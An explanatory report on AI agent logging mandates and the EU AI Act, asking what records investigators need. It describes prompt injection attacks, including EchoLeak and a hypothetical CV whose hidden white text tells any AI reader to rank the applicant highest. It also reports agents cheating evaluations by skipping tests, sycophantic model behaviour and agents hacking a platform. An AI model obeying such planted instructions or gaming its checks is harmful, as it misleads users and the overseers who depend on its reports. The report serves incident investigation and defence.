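# Do Logging Mandates for AI Produce Records That Investigators Can Use?

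## What a logging mandate is and what would make its records useful

A logging mandate is a legal duty to record specified events automatically and to keep the record for a set time. Airlines and financial firms have worked under such duties for decades. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires automatic recording in "high-risk" AI systems, which include software for hiring and credit scoring. One argument for such a duty is that AI systems will sometimes fail, and someone will then have to work out what happened.

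That job is harder with AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by using tools such as a browser, an account or a shell (a program that runs typed commands). The question is whether an incident investigator or a safety researcher could learn from mandated records what an agent did and why, since a log can exist without showing either.

Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, describes two agents in one organisation. Agent A is allowed to read a "deal room" of confidential documents, and Agent B is allowed to send messages to the trading desk. The log lists both actions as permitted, but it doesn't show whether anything from the deal room reached the traders, because it contains no link between what A read and what B sent. Janssen argues that a record can support such a finding only if it includes both the legal category of each event, such as whether a document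 was confidential, and the relation between events, such as whether a message derived from that document. This is a logical claim, since Janssen defines a "bare" log as one that lacks this information and so cannot support the finding. A planned experiment with three panels of experts, each working from a different grade of record, had no results to report by July 2026. Finding out how much of this information real logs lack would require measuring them.

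### What an agent run consists of

An agent is built around a model, usually a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. The model cannot send an email or delete a file by itself. It relies on the scaffold, the ordinary software around it, which builds the prompts, passes on the model's requests to use tools, and applies filters.

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the week's invoices. The scaffold combines the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and a description of the available tools into one input. The model produces a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, and then a request to search the inbox. The scaffold runs the search, adds the result to the next input and calls the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final answer or the run hits a limit.

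A failure can start anywhere in that loop. An email may carry hidden instructions that divert the agent, an attack known as prompt injection, and a filter in the scaffold may miss it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions a possible failure that involves no attacker, in which a coding agent leaves a bug in place because it never received all the error messages from the terminal. The model's text might look sensible in such a case, and an investigator could find the fault only by comparing what the terminal produced with what the scaffold passed on.

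An event log of the invoice run would list discrete events with times and identifiers. It would show, for example, that a particular agent, acting for a particular user, searched a particular mailbox at 10:02 and started a payment at 10:03. A transcript is the full sequence of inputs, reasoning text, tool calls, tool results and outputs. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) uses "log" for any record that an AI system generates, including transcripts. The distinction between event logs and transcripts still matters, because a company can easily have one without the other. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, the audit log contains the time, the user and resource identifiers, and a transcript number. The conversation text is stored elsewhere, and an administrator can set its retention period to zero days. An investigator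 with only the audit log could establish that a conversation took place and who took part, but not what the user asked for.

The reasoning trace in a transcript sometimes explains an agent's action well. Ezell and colleagues cite a case in which an OpenAI agent's chain of thought plainly showed its plan to cheat on an evaluation by skipping the tests of its code. They also warn that a chain of thought does not always match the process that produced the action. Because a trace reads like an explanation, investigators may be tempted to rely on it more than on the rest of the transcript. They have to treat it as evidence about the cause and check it against the rest of the record.

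### What the records are for

People keep records of a system for at least five purposes: proving compliance, routine monitoring, assigning liability, finding causes, and research across many cases. Each purpose requires different information, so a record that serves one well may be nearly useless for another.

Checking compliance requires the least detail, since the record has to hold only the facts that a rule mentions. Monitoring may need no stored record at all. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) compares it to a filter in a messaging app, which can delete a harmful message at once without anyone keeping the chat. For liability, the record has to link an action to a user, a deployer (the party that uses or operates the system) or a developer. This can be possible even when the cause of the action is unclear. For example, a firm may owe its customer compensation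 for an unauthorised payment regardless of what led the model to request it.

Finding causes means establishing why an event happened, usually so that somebody can prevent the next one. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) separates this work from continuous monitoring and pre-deployment audits because an investigator's findings must survive a challenge in court or before a regulator. For AI agents, *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) distinguishes the step at which an outcome became inevitable from the step whose own action made the difference. If an agent paid a forged invoice, the payment request made the outcome inevitable, but the inbox search that brought up the forgery may have made the difference. Either step can reasonably be called the cause, and the choice between them affects what gets repaired.

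Research across cases instead requires many comparable records. A researcher who wants to know how often agents follow hidden instructions can learn more from a thousand such records, even if they are only moderately detailed, than from a single perfect one.

American truck logs show how much these purposes can differ. Most commercial trucks in the United States carry an electronic logging device, which is used to enforce the limits on drivers' working hours. According to the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), the device automatically records the date, time, location, engine hours, miles driven and the identity of the driver, vehicle and company. Nobody may erase the original entries, and the company must keep them for six months. If a truck leaves the road on a bend, the log will establish whether the driver had exceeded the permitted hours, and it may suggest fatigue.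 But FMCSA does not require the device to record speed, braking or steering, and it need record location only once an hour while the truck is moving. An investigator could not tell from the log whether the brakes failed, even if the log were authentic, contained everything the rule requires and fully proved compliance.

### Two older regimes and the AI Act

Flight recorder rules require aircraft to carry a crash-protected device that stores measurements of their motion, controls and systems. Each measured quantity, such as altitude or rudder pedal position, is called a "parameter". The device timestamps its data and overwrites the oldest, so it typically holds the last 17 to 25 hours, according to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), which proposes an equivalent device for robots.

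Trade reporting rules require financial firms to send their regulator a transaction report, in a fixed format, for each completed trade. Related rules require order records, which cover instructions to trade, including changes and cancellations that never lead to a trade. Regulators can then link one trader's activity across firms. Chan and colleagues note that the US derivatives regulator collects identifying details on large traders for this purpose.

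The AI Act's main logging provision, Article 12, requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for" the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international document with more than 100 contributors, lists the provision's aims as identifying emerging risks, helping to monitor systems after they go on the market, and enabling oversight of their operation. Mahale reports that the EU has postponed this duty from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists. There is therefore not yet a body of investigations that used these records.

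That is one reason to look at aircraft and markets, where logging mandates are older. In both, the law requires what would otherwise be only good practice, people make records routinely before anyone knows of a problem, and outside investigators have worked with those records in many cases. Both show what a mandate can achieve once it has had time to mature.

AI agents differ from aircraft and trades in one important respect, which is that their tasks are open-ended. Engineers know which variables matter on an aircraft and can list them in advance. A trade has a standard form: an instrument, a price, a quantity, a time and two parties. But the same agent might fill in a tax form in the morning and alter a database in the afternoon, and the fact that explains a failure might be one sentence on a web page it opened. No regulator can write a field for that sentence. The obvious substitute is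 to keep the whole text, but this brings in private data and a large volume of material, problems that altitude readings do not have.

Trade reporting is a closer model than the flight recorder in another respect. The traces of an agent run, like those of a trading strategy, may be held by several firms, whereas a flight recorder sits inside one aircraft.

### Seven tests of a useful record

A record helps an investigator only if it passes every one of several tests. The truck log, for example, does well on integrity but fails on content. People who must design for *Article 12* have already raised similar questions. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes questions for builders of hiring systems about the level of detail, format, timestamps, the role of outside components, storage, tampering alerts, and search.

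*Content* is the test of whether the record holds the facts needed to answer the question. For a question about causes, these often include the model's input and output text. Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which an email with hidden instructions could extract confidential data. From public accounts, they could name likely factors but could not tell whether the model had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from a genuine request or had distinguished them and complied anyway.

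*Coverage* is the extent to which the records of all the parties involved, taken together, span the whole run. The deployer can usually capture everything that goes into and out of an agent. A company that supplies a tool receives only the requests to its own service, but it may be the only party with a record of what those requests did there. Coverage is harder to achieve when several agents work together, since no single log then captures the complete decision, according to *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026).

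The *timing* test is whether the recorded times are precise enough, and the different clocks close enough together, to put events in order. Truck logs may drift up to ten minutes from standard time, which barely affects a count of working hours. But an agent can take dozens of actions in ten minutes, so the same drift could leave an investigator unable to tell whether a suspicious email came before or after a payment, when that order is the main clue.

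*Integrity* means that nobody can alter or delete entries without leaving a sign of it. Engineers know how to do this well, so people may mistake a tamper-evident log for a sufficient one. Janssen's deal-room log could be tamper-evident and still not prove the leak. Tamper-evidence also does not help if somebody chose at the outset not to record awkward events.

*Retention* means that the record still exists when someone needs it. A flight recorder needs to hold only a day of data because a crash is obvious, but harm from an agent may take much longer to surface. Chan and colleagues describe a hiring agent whose bias might become apparent only in the pattern of many decisions over a long period. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 the AI company Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, kept them for up to two years where it detected a breach of its usage policies, and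 had agreements with some approved customers to store nothing by default.

The *access* test is whether the investigator can obtain the records and, where the question requires it, the model. A duty to keep records does little for an outsider without a right to see them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a hypothetical case in which a financial firm's assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction. The firm has the prompts, the logs and the documents the assistant retrieved, but cannot inspect the model. The model's provider can check whether someone poisoned the training data. An outside regulator starts with only the harmful outputs and whatever the others agree to hand over. All three could investigate competently and still reach different conclusions, and the regulator's would be the least certain.

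*Readability* is whether an investigator can find and interpret the relevant part of everything the system records. In one exercise that Dubois and colleagues describe, agents made 400 attempts at cybersecurity puzzles, and each attempt could run to 2.5 million tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly two million words. The team could not read everything, so when they suspected that models were refusing parts of the task, they searched for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry". The search found a few refusals, but a manual check found others that were worded differently. They concluded that they needed a more sophisticated method, and the guide describes scanners that use a language model to read the transcripts. Such scanners make large volumes manageable, but the investigator also has to check for the scanners' own errors.

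## What investigators and safety researchers say they need from agent records

In 2024, Chan and colleagues made an early proposal for activity logs on AI agents. They defined a log as a record of certain inputs and outputs, and left the level of detail open. A deployer might keep only summaries, or only actions above a certain significance, while a regulator could demand a full record of an agent that works in a high-risk setting. They suggested that tool suppliers could keep logs too. They also argued that logs may have to outlast the agent, because a user can continue its work by starting a second agent with its memory. They offered these ideas as options for further study and did not settle which items an investigator would use. Carson Ezell and Alan Chan, who both worked on the proposal, took up that question in 2025 with Xavier Roberts-Gaal.

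### Working back from causes to records

Ezell and colleagues begin with the possible causes of an incident and ask what information would help test each one. They borrow from aviation accident investigation, where "human factors" methods treat an accident as the end of a chain that runs from an organisation's practices down to one person's mistake. Their version for agents sorts the causes into three groups.

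*System factors* are features of the agent that stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data, the feedback and learning methods that shape the model, the system prompt and the scaffolding. In May 2025, for example, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

*Contextual factors* are the task, the tools and the information available in one particular use of an agent. A customer support agent may normally look up a customer's orders, but give generic advice when the order system limits the number of requests. Anyone who saw only the advice might blame the model rather than the request limit.

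*Cognitive errors* are flaws in how the agent carried out the task. Ezell and colleagues divide them into errors of observation, understanding, decision-making and execution, and stress that these labels describe visible behaviour and do not imply a human-like mind. Their example is a coding assistant asked to add payments to a web application. It could overlook existing code and plan to duplicate it (observation), fail to grasp that a subscription means charging customers repeatedly (understanding), build its own form for card details when a safer ready-made one is available (decision-making), or leave out error handling (execution).

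One incident can have causes from several groups. If hidden text on a web page leads an agent to send private data to a stranger, the page is a contextual factor and the scaffolding's failure to screen it is a system factor. Separating the two is useful because blocking the site addresses the first, while the second requires better screening.

Ezell and colleagues then match each item of information to the causes it could help to identify. In condensed form, their scheme looks like this:

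| Information | Causes it can help to test |
|---|---|
| System prompt; logs of each scaffolding component; system documentation and change logs; artifacts such as the scaffolding code | System factors |
| User's prompt; outside information such as web pages; each tool's identity, version, functions, instructions, access requirements, stored user data, state and errors | Contextual factors |
| Reasoning trace; the model's responses and actions; metadata such as timestamps and identifiers | All three groups |
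| Settings such as model version, temperature and random seed; access to the model and system | All three groups, mainly by letting an investigator reconstruct the incident |

Cognitive errors have the fewest entries. Apart from what is needed to rerun the incident, the only relevant items are the reasoning trace, the model's responses and actions, and the metadata. Metadata alone would be of little use to an investigator, since a timestamp cannot show that an agent misread an email. A deployer who keeps an event log but discards the transcript therefore loses most of the direct evidence of what the agent got wrong.

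The scheme also understates how much its items depend on one another. It links the user's prompt only to contextual factors, but nobody can tell whether an agent misunderstood a request without reading the request.

Even a full transcript can omit important facts. When an agent operates a browser, its log may consist of screenshots, which might not show whether the user or the agent had accepted a data collection policy in an earlier session. Ezell and colleagues therefore want developers to record the state of the tool before, during and after the run, including details such as the contents of a shopping cart.

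Full access does not guarantee an answer either. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company could inspect the model, training data and change history, but concluded only that several changes that had each looked beneficial "may have played a part" in combination.

### The questions EchoLeak left open

Ezell and colleagues examine one case in detail, the EchoLeak flaw, which let a malicious email extract confidential data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without the user clicking on anything. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it.

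The public advisories explained that much but left questions open in every group of causes. The scaffolding had evidently let a malicious input in and confidential data out, but its design was not public, so outsiders could not tell whether a filter was missing or had failed. An attacker could clearly place an email in an inbox that Copilot read, but outsiders did not know what kind of wording would trigger the leak. It also remained unclear whether the model had recognised the hidden commands for what they were.

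Ezell and colleagues ask for three kinds of record to narrow this down. Activity logs would show the email as Copilot took it in, the intermediate prompts and the output. A reasoning trace might show how the model ranked the hidden instructions against the user's request, although such traces do not always reflect the model's actual reasoning. Documentation of Copilot's defences, with a change log that covers the patch, would help an investigator judge whether Microsoft had removed the cause or only blocked one version of the attack.

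The case supports the view that public advisories give too little detail to identify causes. It is weaker evidence that the three records would be enough, because Ezell and colleagues did not have them to test. Later proposals have the same weakness. They rest on expert judgement and on invented or public examples, and none reports an experiment comparing investigators' findings with and without a particular item in the records, so they are best read as reasoned lists of what might matter.

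### Credentials, memory and delegation

When an incident is an attack, investigators also need to know how the intruder got in and whose authority the agent was using. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts from universities and industry to list what a report on a compromised agent should contain, adding several items to the earlier framework. The AI Act's logging articles do not prescribe specific fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation.

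One addition is a record of everything the agent reads from and writes to its memory, the information it keeps for later use. An attacker can plant text there a little at a time, and the run that causes harm may look normal unless the investigator can find out when each piece of text was added.

An agent may act with a particular user's permissions or under its own separate identity, and this can change from one tool call to the next. Pustozerova and colleagues want the record to include the identity behind each call and the authentication tokens, the digital credentials that a tool accepts as proof of permission. Without them, an investigator may be unable to tell whether the agent bypassed an access control or somebody had given it too much access.

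Delegation also makes faults harder to trace. Suppose an employee sends instructions to a scheduling agent, which then sends instructions to an agent that pays invoices. If a wrong payment goes out, the employee may have asked for it, the scheduling agent may have been working from poisoned data, or the message between the two agents may have been garbled. The payment agent's log would look much the same in each case. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore ask for records of the whole chain back to the person or agent that started the task, including all messages between agents. They point out that a fault can lie in how components interact even when each one works as expected.

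They also want reports to distinguish what an agent could do from what it did. A report would list the tools available to the agent and the tools it used, with the arguments and responses. It would also distinguish the intended level of autonomy from the actual level. A designer may intend a human to approve every piece of code before it runs, while a user lets the agent run code continuously without reviewing it. A report that gave only the intended level would lead an investigator to look for a human check that never took place.

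More detail is not always more informative, however. A web agent's log might record that it clicked on a certain region of a page, when an investigator needs to know that it clicked the "approve" button. Pustozerova and colleagues call this difference the "semantic gap" and list how to bridge it among their open research questions. They also leave open how much activity before and after an incident a log has to cover.

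### What the people around the agent did

Many agents share decisions with people, and a complete technical log may contain little about what those people did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, attributes many serious failures to unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised, rather than to an isolated model output. Its proposed log would record when authority passed between person and system, whether the system kept to its declared role, where human checks took place, how the participants corrected misunderstandings, and who was responsible for the final decision.

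The paper illustrates this with an invented hiring process and with *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian case about wrong advice that an airline's chatbot gave a passenger. In hiring, software can easily record a recruiter's click of approval on every rejection, but an investigator would want to know whether the recruiter read any of the applications, which is harder to record. Janssen similarly argues that a log can meet the letter of a legal recording duty without being evidence that effective oversight was possible.

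This is partly because developers keep most traces for their own purposes. According to *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), these traces help developers reproduce failures and evaluators score tasks, and they can be complete for those purposes but omit what an affected person needs. A tool history may show that an agent sent a message, but not which request authorised the recipient, whether the message included private data, or who can retract it.

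Some of the missing evidence lies outside the agent. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) asks organisations to preserve their documented safeguards, their approval and escalation procedures, and any design changes after deployment. These records could show, for instance, that a manager had widened the agent's permissions a week before it made a payment. The agent's transcript would contain the payment but probably not the manager's decision.

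### One complete run or many comparable ones

A case investigator and a safety researcher would ask the same deployer for different records. The investigator has to explain one event and needs a complete record of that run, which depends largely on what the deployer saved at the time. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank the evidence in an AI system by how quickly it disappears. They place the assembled context window near the top. This is the full text that the model received for one step, including the system prompt and any retrieved documents, and it usually vanishes with the request unless someone logs it. The document store lasts longer but keeps changing, so a copy made a week later may no longer contain, for example, a forged invoice that the system retrieved.

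The investigator also needs the exact model version and its settings, including the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, and the random seed, the number from which that randomness starts. In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's hypothetical case of the fraudulent financial assistant, the regulator saves the transcripts and the version name, then learns that the provider has already updated the model, so a replay would test a different system. To prevent this, they propose "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped link between a piece of behaviour and the model version, configuration and retrieved data behind it. Even with the right version, an agent may act differently the second time, so an investigator should run the replay repeatedly before drawing a conclusion.

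Safety researchers need records of many runs, not only the failures. Records of a hundred leaks like EchoLeak could suggest how such attacks work, but not how likely one is to succeed. To estimate that, researchers also need records of runs in which an agent encountered hidden instructions and ignored them, and of near misses in which it began to comply but a filter stopped it. Sidhu and colleagues observe that mature high-risk fields collect near misses systematically, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident excludes near misses because it covers only harm that has occurred.

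Making records easier to compare can leave out details needed to understand a single case. Ezell and colleagues mention two accidents that involved the same self-driving vehicle and similar harms, one triggered by unexpected braking and the other by a misidentified stop sign. A database with broad categories might file both as collisions and hide the difference that matters for repair.

Researchers who want to explain a pattern need access to the model too. The Decoder reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked for such access after OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. METR wants independent investigators to be able to run all the models involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts or work in the original environments, and interview staff. It also wants them to search the training data with automated classifiers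 to see how often similar incidents occurred during training. For deeper inquiries it suggests ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. No deployment log could supply the findings of the search or the ablation tests, because both concern what happened before deployment.

### Privacy, trade secrets and cost

The most serious objection to complete logs is privacy. Chan and colleagues warn that if agents take over much of what people do, information about an agent may amount to information about its user, which governments or companies could use for surveillance. An agent that pays invoices has read someone's mail, and its log may also contain passwords. Authentication tokens help an investigator establish identity, but a thief could use them too.

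They reply that records should be kept, with limits on who can see what. They suggest varying how detailed the records are (aggregated, without names, or identifiable) and how many are shared (everything, the results of approved searches, or specified records on request). A researcher who needs a base rate could use records from many runs with the names removed, while a case investigator with a compelling reason could obtain one identifiable record, perhaps after an independent adjudicator approved the request. *When Agents Act Unwatched* similarly recommends limiting what the records may be used for, granting access by role, and providing a way to extract only the minimum evidence needed for a dispute.

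These safeguards have drawbacks. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from supposedly anonymous data, and they accept that collecting less data can make an incident harder to trace. Deleting personal material in advance may also remove the only sentence that explains a failure.

Trade secrets raise a similar problem, because system prompts, scaffolding code and model weights are valuable to competitors. Ezell and colleagues propose that companies give investigators supervised access, on site or through a special interface. They point to the British and American government institutes that tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release. Pustozerova and colleagues add that an attacker might provoke an incident to force a company to disclose secrets in its report. They therefore distinguish the evidence a company should keep from the smaller part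 it should disclose. Companies may also fear that a detailed record will count against them in court. Pustozerova and colleagues cite EU aviation law, which requires people to report safety occurrences but removes identifying details and protects those who report from punishment.

The resources that logging requires are harder to judge from the published evidence. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes one company that spent about 32 person-hours installing Langfuse, an open-source logging tool. Its developers could then inspect the model's calls and diagnose errors. That is a small amount of work, but the figure excludes long-term storage and the time needed to read the logs. The logs also recorded only which customer organisation was behind each use. Recording which individual had checked a result would have required changes to the login and logging systems, and might have conflicted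 with privacy.

Ezell and colleagues recommend tiered retention to limit cost and intrusion. A company would keep complete logs for an initial period and extend it if an investigation became necessary. The initial period would be longer where harm is more likely or more severe, for example when an agent helps with financial decisions or can make purchases from a user's account. Incident reports would contain redacted extracts, and investigators could request the rest.

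This approach fails if nobody notices the incident before the initial period ends. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The figure may not apply to agents, since it covers incidents in running a cloud service, but it suggests that a company should not rely on automated alarms alone to decide which logs to save.

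### Zero-retention contracts

Tiered retention cannot help under a zero-retention contract, because the provider keeps no prompts or responses after processing them. Ezell and colleagues concede that a full investigation may then be impossible and suggest that strict eligibility rules for such contracts could at least reduce misuse.

The leading AI companies disagreed in 2026 about whether to retain prompts and outputs. From 9 June, Anthropic required that they be kept for 30 days for its most capable models, on every platform that offered those models. OpenAI continued to offer zero retention, although it acknowledged in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that some serious risks may become visible only across several interactions. To address this, it introduced an automated system that looks for such patterns and sends the company a limited signal naming the type of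 activity. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, OpenAI's staff still cannot open the content. The customer investigates and may voluntarily hand over material.

Business customers objected to Anthropic's own data retention requirement, and the company dropped it less than three months after introducing it, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Under the planned replacement, customers with zero-retention policies would hold the data themselves or with particular cloud companies.

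A case investigator could obtain a record from such a customer if the customer had kept it and either agreed to share it or was legally required to. A safety researcher who wanted a base rate would have to persuade many customers one by one. The provider's signals would not be a substitute, because the researcher would get a count of alarms without the text that could distinguish real attacks from false alarms.

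## What the EU AI Act requires to be recorded

Article 12 of the AI Act, which covers logging, is fewer than 200 words long. Other articles specify how long companies must keep the logs, which authorities may see them, and what a company must do after a serious incident. Together, these articles require companies to keep some record of every high-risk system, but for most systems the company that builds the system largely decides what the record contains.

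The EU postponed these duties with an amending law in July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Its preamble cites late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The law came into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

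artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* now lists two start dates above the article's unchanged wording. The article will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III. These include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices, it will apply from 2 August 2028.

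Part of the mandate may not apply to some of those products. The amended text, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets the European Commission limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which include the main logging articles, where a product's own safety law protects people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the products and the limits.

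### The duty to record events

The words "technically allow for" in *Article 12*, part of the European Commission's online edition of the Act, mean that a provider has to build a system that can keep a log. They don't require the deployer to leave logging on, and the articles on storage cover only logs that the system has generated. A regulator would probably reply that recording is hardly automatic if a customer can turn it off. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions for use, which can require logging to stay on. It is therefore reasonable to read the Act as requiring deployers to keep logging on, but that reading depends on combining several articles.

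The next paragraph of Article 12 requires a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system". The system must be able to record events relevant to three tasks:

- identifying situations in which the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or may undergo a "substantial modification" (an unplanned change after release that affects its compliance or its intended purpose);
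- post-market monitoring, which is the provider's own follow-up of how the system performs in use;
- the deployer's monitoring of the system's operation.

The list does not include working out why a particular decision went wrong. A log built for the listed tasks may still help, since a provider who wants to spot dangerous situations needs some of the same facts. But much monitoring uses aggregate figures. A provider could track the weekly rejection rates of men and women and notice a worrying gap, but be unable to reconstruct a single rejection.

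Of the uses the Act lists, which include hiring and credit scoring, only remote biometric identification has a fixed minimum for what its logs must contain. An example is a camera network that compares faces in a crowd with a database. The log must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. This is enough to investigate the most obvious failure, a false match. If the police stopped the wrong person, an investigator could find the image behind the match and ask the named officers why they accepted it. The required contents do not include the system's confidence or the images that produced no match. Without those images, a researcher could not use the log to estimate how often the system misses people.

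### Who keeps the logs and who may see them

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs that their high-risk systems generate, and Article 26(6) places the same duty on deployers. The retention period must suit the system's purpose and be at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Six months is short for harms that emerge slowly, such as those from the biased hiring agent that Chan and colleagues describe. Providers must keep the technical documentation, which describes the system's design and testing, for ten years. An investigator who starts work in the third year may therefore have the full documentation but find that the logs of what the system did have been deleted.

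Both duties extend only to logs under the company's control. In many products, different companies control different logs. A software firm might sell a hiring agent as an online service, run it on a language model from a second company, and use a third company's tool to extract text from CVs. The employer may hold little more than the final scores. The model company may have the full prompts, but supplying a component does not make it the provider of the high-risk system. Article 25 requires the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The agreement could cover logs, though the Act doesn't explicitly require this.

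Under Article 21, a competent authority can demand access to a provider's logs by making a reasoned request, but only if the provider controls them. Deployers have a general duty to cooperate with authorities. A rejected applicant has no right to see the log, though Article 86 entitles people to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions about them. The logging articles give independent researchers no right of access.

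Which authority may request the logs depends on who built the system. The amending regulation gives the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, exclusive supervision of most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. National authorities still supervise a hiring agent that an independent firm builds on another company's model. When a national authority asks the AI Office to act on a system the office supervises, the office has up to four months to say whether it will. Two-thirds of the minimum retention period for logs could pass in that time, and the logging articles do not expressly require anyone to preserve a log after a complaint.

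### Monitoring and serious incidents

Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their high-risk systems perform throughout their lifetime, including, where relevant, how they interact with other AI systems. The data may come from deployers or other sources. This gives providers a reason to build better logs than Article 12 requires, but the monitoring is meant to check that systems still comply with the Act.

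Article 73 covers serious incidents, which the Act defines as incidents or malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. DLA Piper (2025) notes that many of these terms are undefined or vague and that industry has widely criticized them.

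A provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. Without these limits, a company with poor logs might take months to establish a link, or never establish one. Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that the provider may first submit an incomplete report, followed by a complete one.

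The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This is the closest the Act comes to a rule about preserving evidence, but the provider may make the change once it has given notice. The rule also does not expressly require anyone to save the prompts, the retrieved documents or a copy of the old model version. An AI agent's context window disappears at the end of a request unless someone logs it, so much of the evidence may be gone before the duty begins.

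The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reporting duty as an early warning system and a way to hold providers accountable. Elsewhere the Commission also lists quick action and public trust as aims. A regulator can pursue all these aims with a report that describes the harm and the remedy but gives little detail about the cause.

### What the standards may add

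The EU often writes product laws in general terms and leaves the detail to standards bodies. A company that follows a "harmonised" standard, one whose reference the EU has published for this purpose, is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Two logging standards are being developed.

The international standard is ISO/IEC 24970. According to its abstract, on StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, it will provide common capabilities, requirements and an "information model" for logging events, for use alongside a risk management system. An information model normally defines the kinds of entry in a log and how they relate to one another. That could help with Janssen's complaint about logs that list events without the links between them, depending on which links the model includes.

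The European standard prEN 18229-1 covers terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for logging. It is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, and it isn't specific to any sector, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*. A hiring agent and a credit-scoring model would therefore have the same general requirements.

Outsiders cannot yet check whether either standard requires systems to log the text of prompts or tool results. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025) went to a vote as a draft between November 2025 and February 2026, but its free preview contains the cover and copyright pages and none of the requirements.

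Neither standard was finished in June, when Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international text had reached its final draft and the European one had gone out for formal comment. DIN, the German standards body, already refers to the international text as "ISO/IEC 24970:2026" in *Artificial intelligence*, its page on the project to adopt it. The European edition of that text has a planned publication date of 14 June 2027, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, and prEN 18229-1 is due on 30 May 2027. If those dates hold, providers of hiring systems will have about six months to build what the standards describe before the legal duty applies. If the dates slip by half a year, the duty will apply before the standards are published.

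### A hiring agent misled by hidden text

Suppose an employer uses an agent to rank 300 applications for one job. The agent opens each CV, extracts the text, compares it with the job description and gives a score. A recruiter then approves a shortlist of ten. One applicant has added an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI system reading the CV to rate this candidate above all others. The recruiter can't see the instruction, but the model receives it with the rest of the text and gives the applicant 97 out of 100, so a better qualified candidate comes eleventh and misses the shortlist.

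This system clearly falls under Annex III, which covers software for filtering applications and evaluating candidates. A provider that wanted a cheap, tidy log might record the items in the middle column below. The right-hand column lists what is missing, sorted by how firmly the Act requires it. No court or authority has ruled on these questions, so the sorting is an interpretation of the text.

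| What an investigator would need | What the minimal log contains | Does the Act require the missing part? |
|---|---|---|
| Time of the run, the vacancy, the applicants | Start and end times, vacancy number, application numbers | Nothing missing |
| Result for each applicant | Score and rank | Nothing missing |
| CV text as the model received it | File number | Arguably |
| Intermediate steps, such as text extraction and searches | Nothing | Arguably |
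| Result of any check for hidden instructions | Nothing | Arguably |
| Exact model version | Product name and release number | Arguably |
| Description of the system's design and later changes | Nothing | Clearly, but in the technical documentation |
| Reasoning trace | Nothing | Left open |
| Temperature, random seed and other settings for a replay | Nothing | Left open |
| What the recruiter read before approving | User number and time of approval | Left open |

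The Act clearly requires only one of the missing items, and that item belongs in a different document. Whether the Act requires the items that would show what happened in this particular run is arguable or open.

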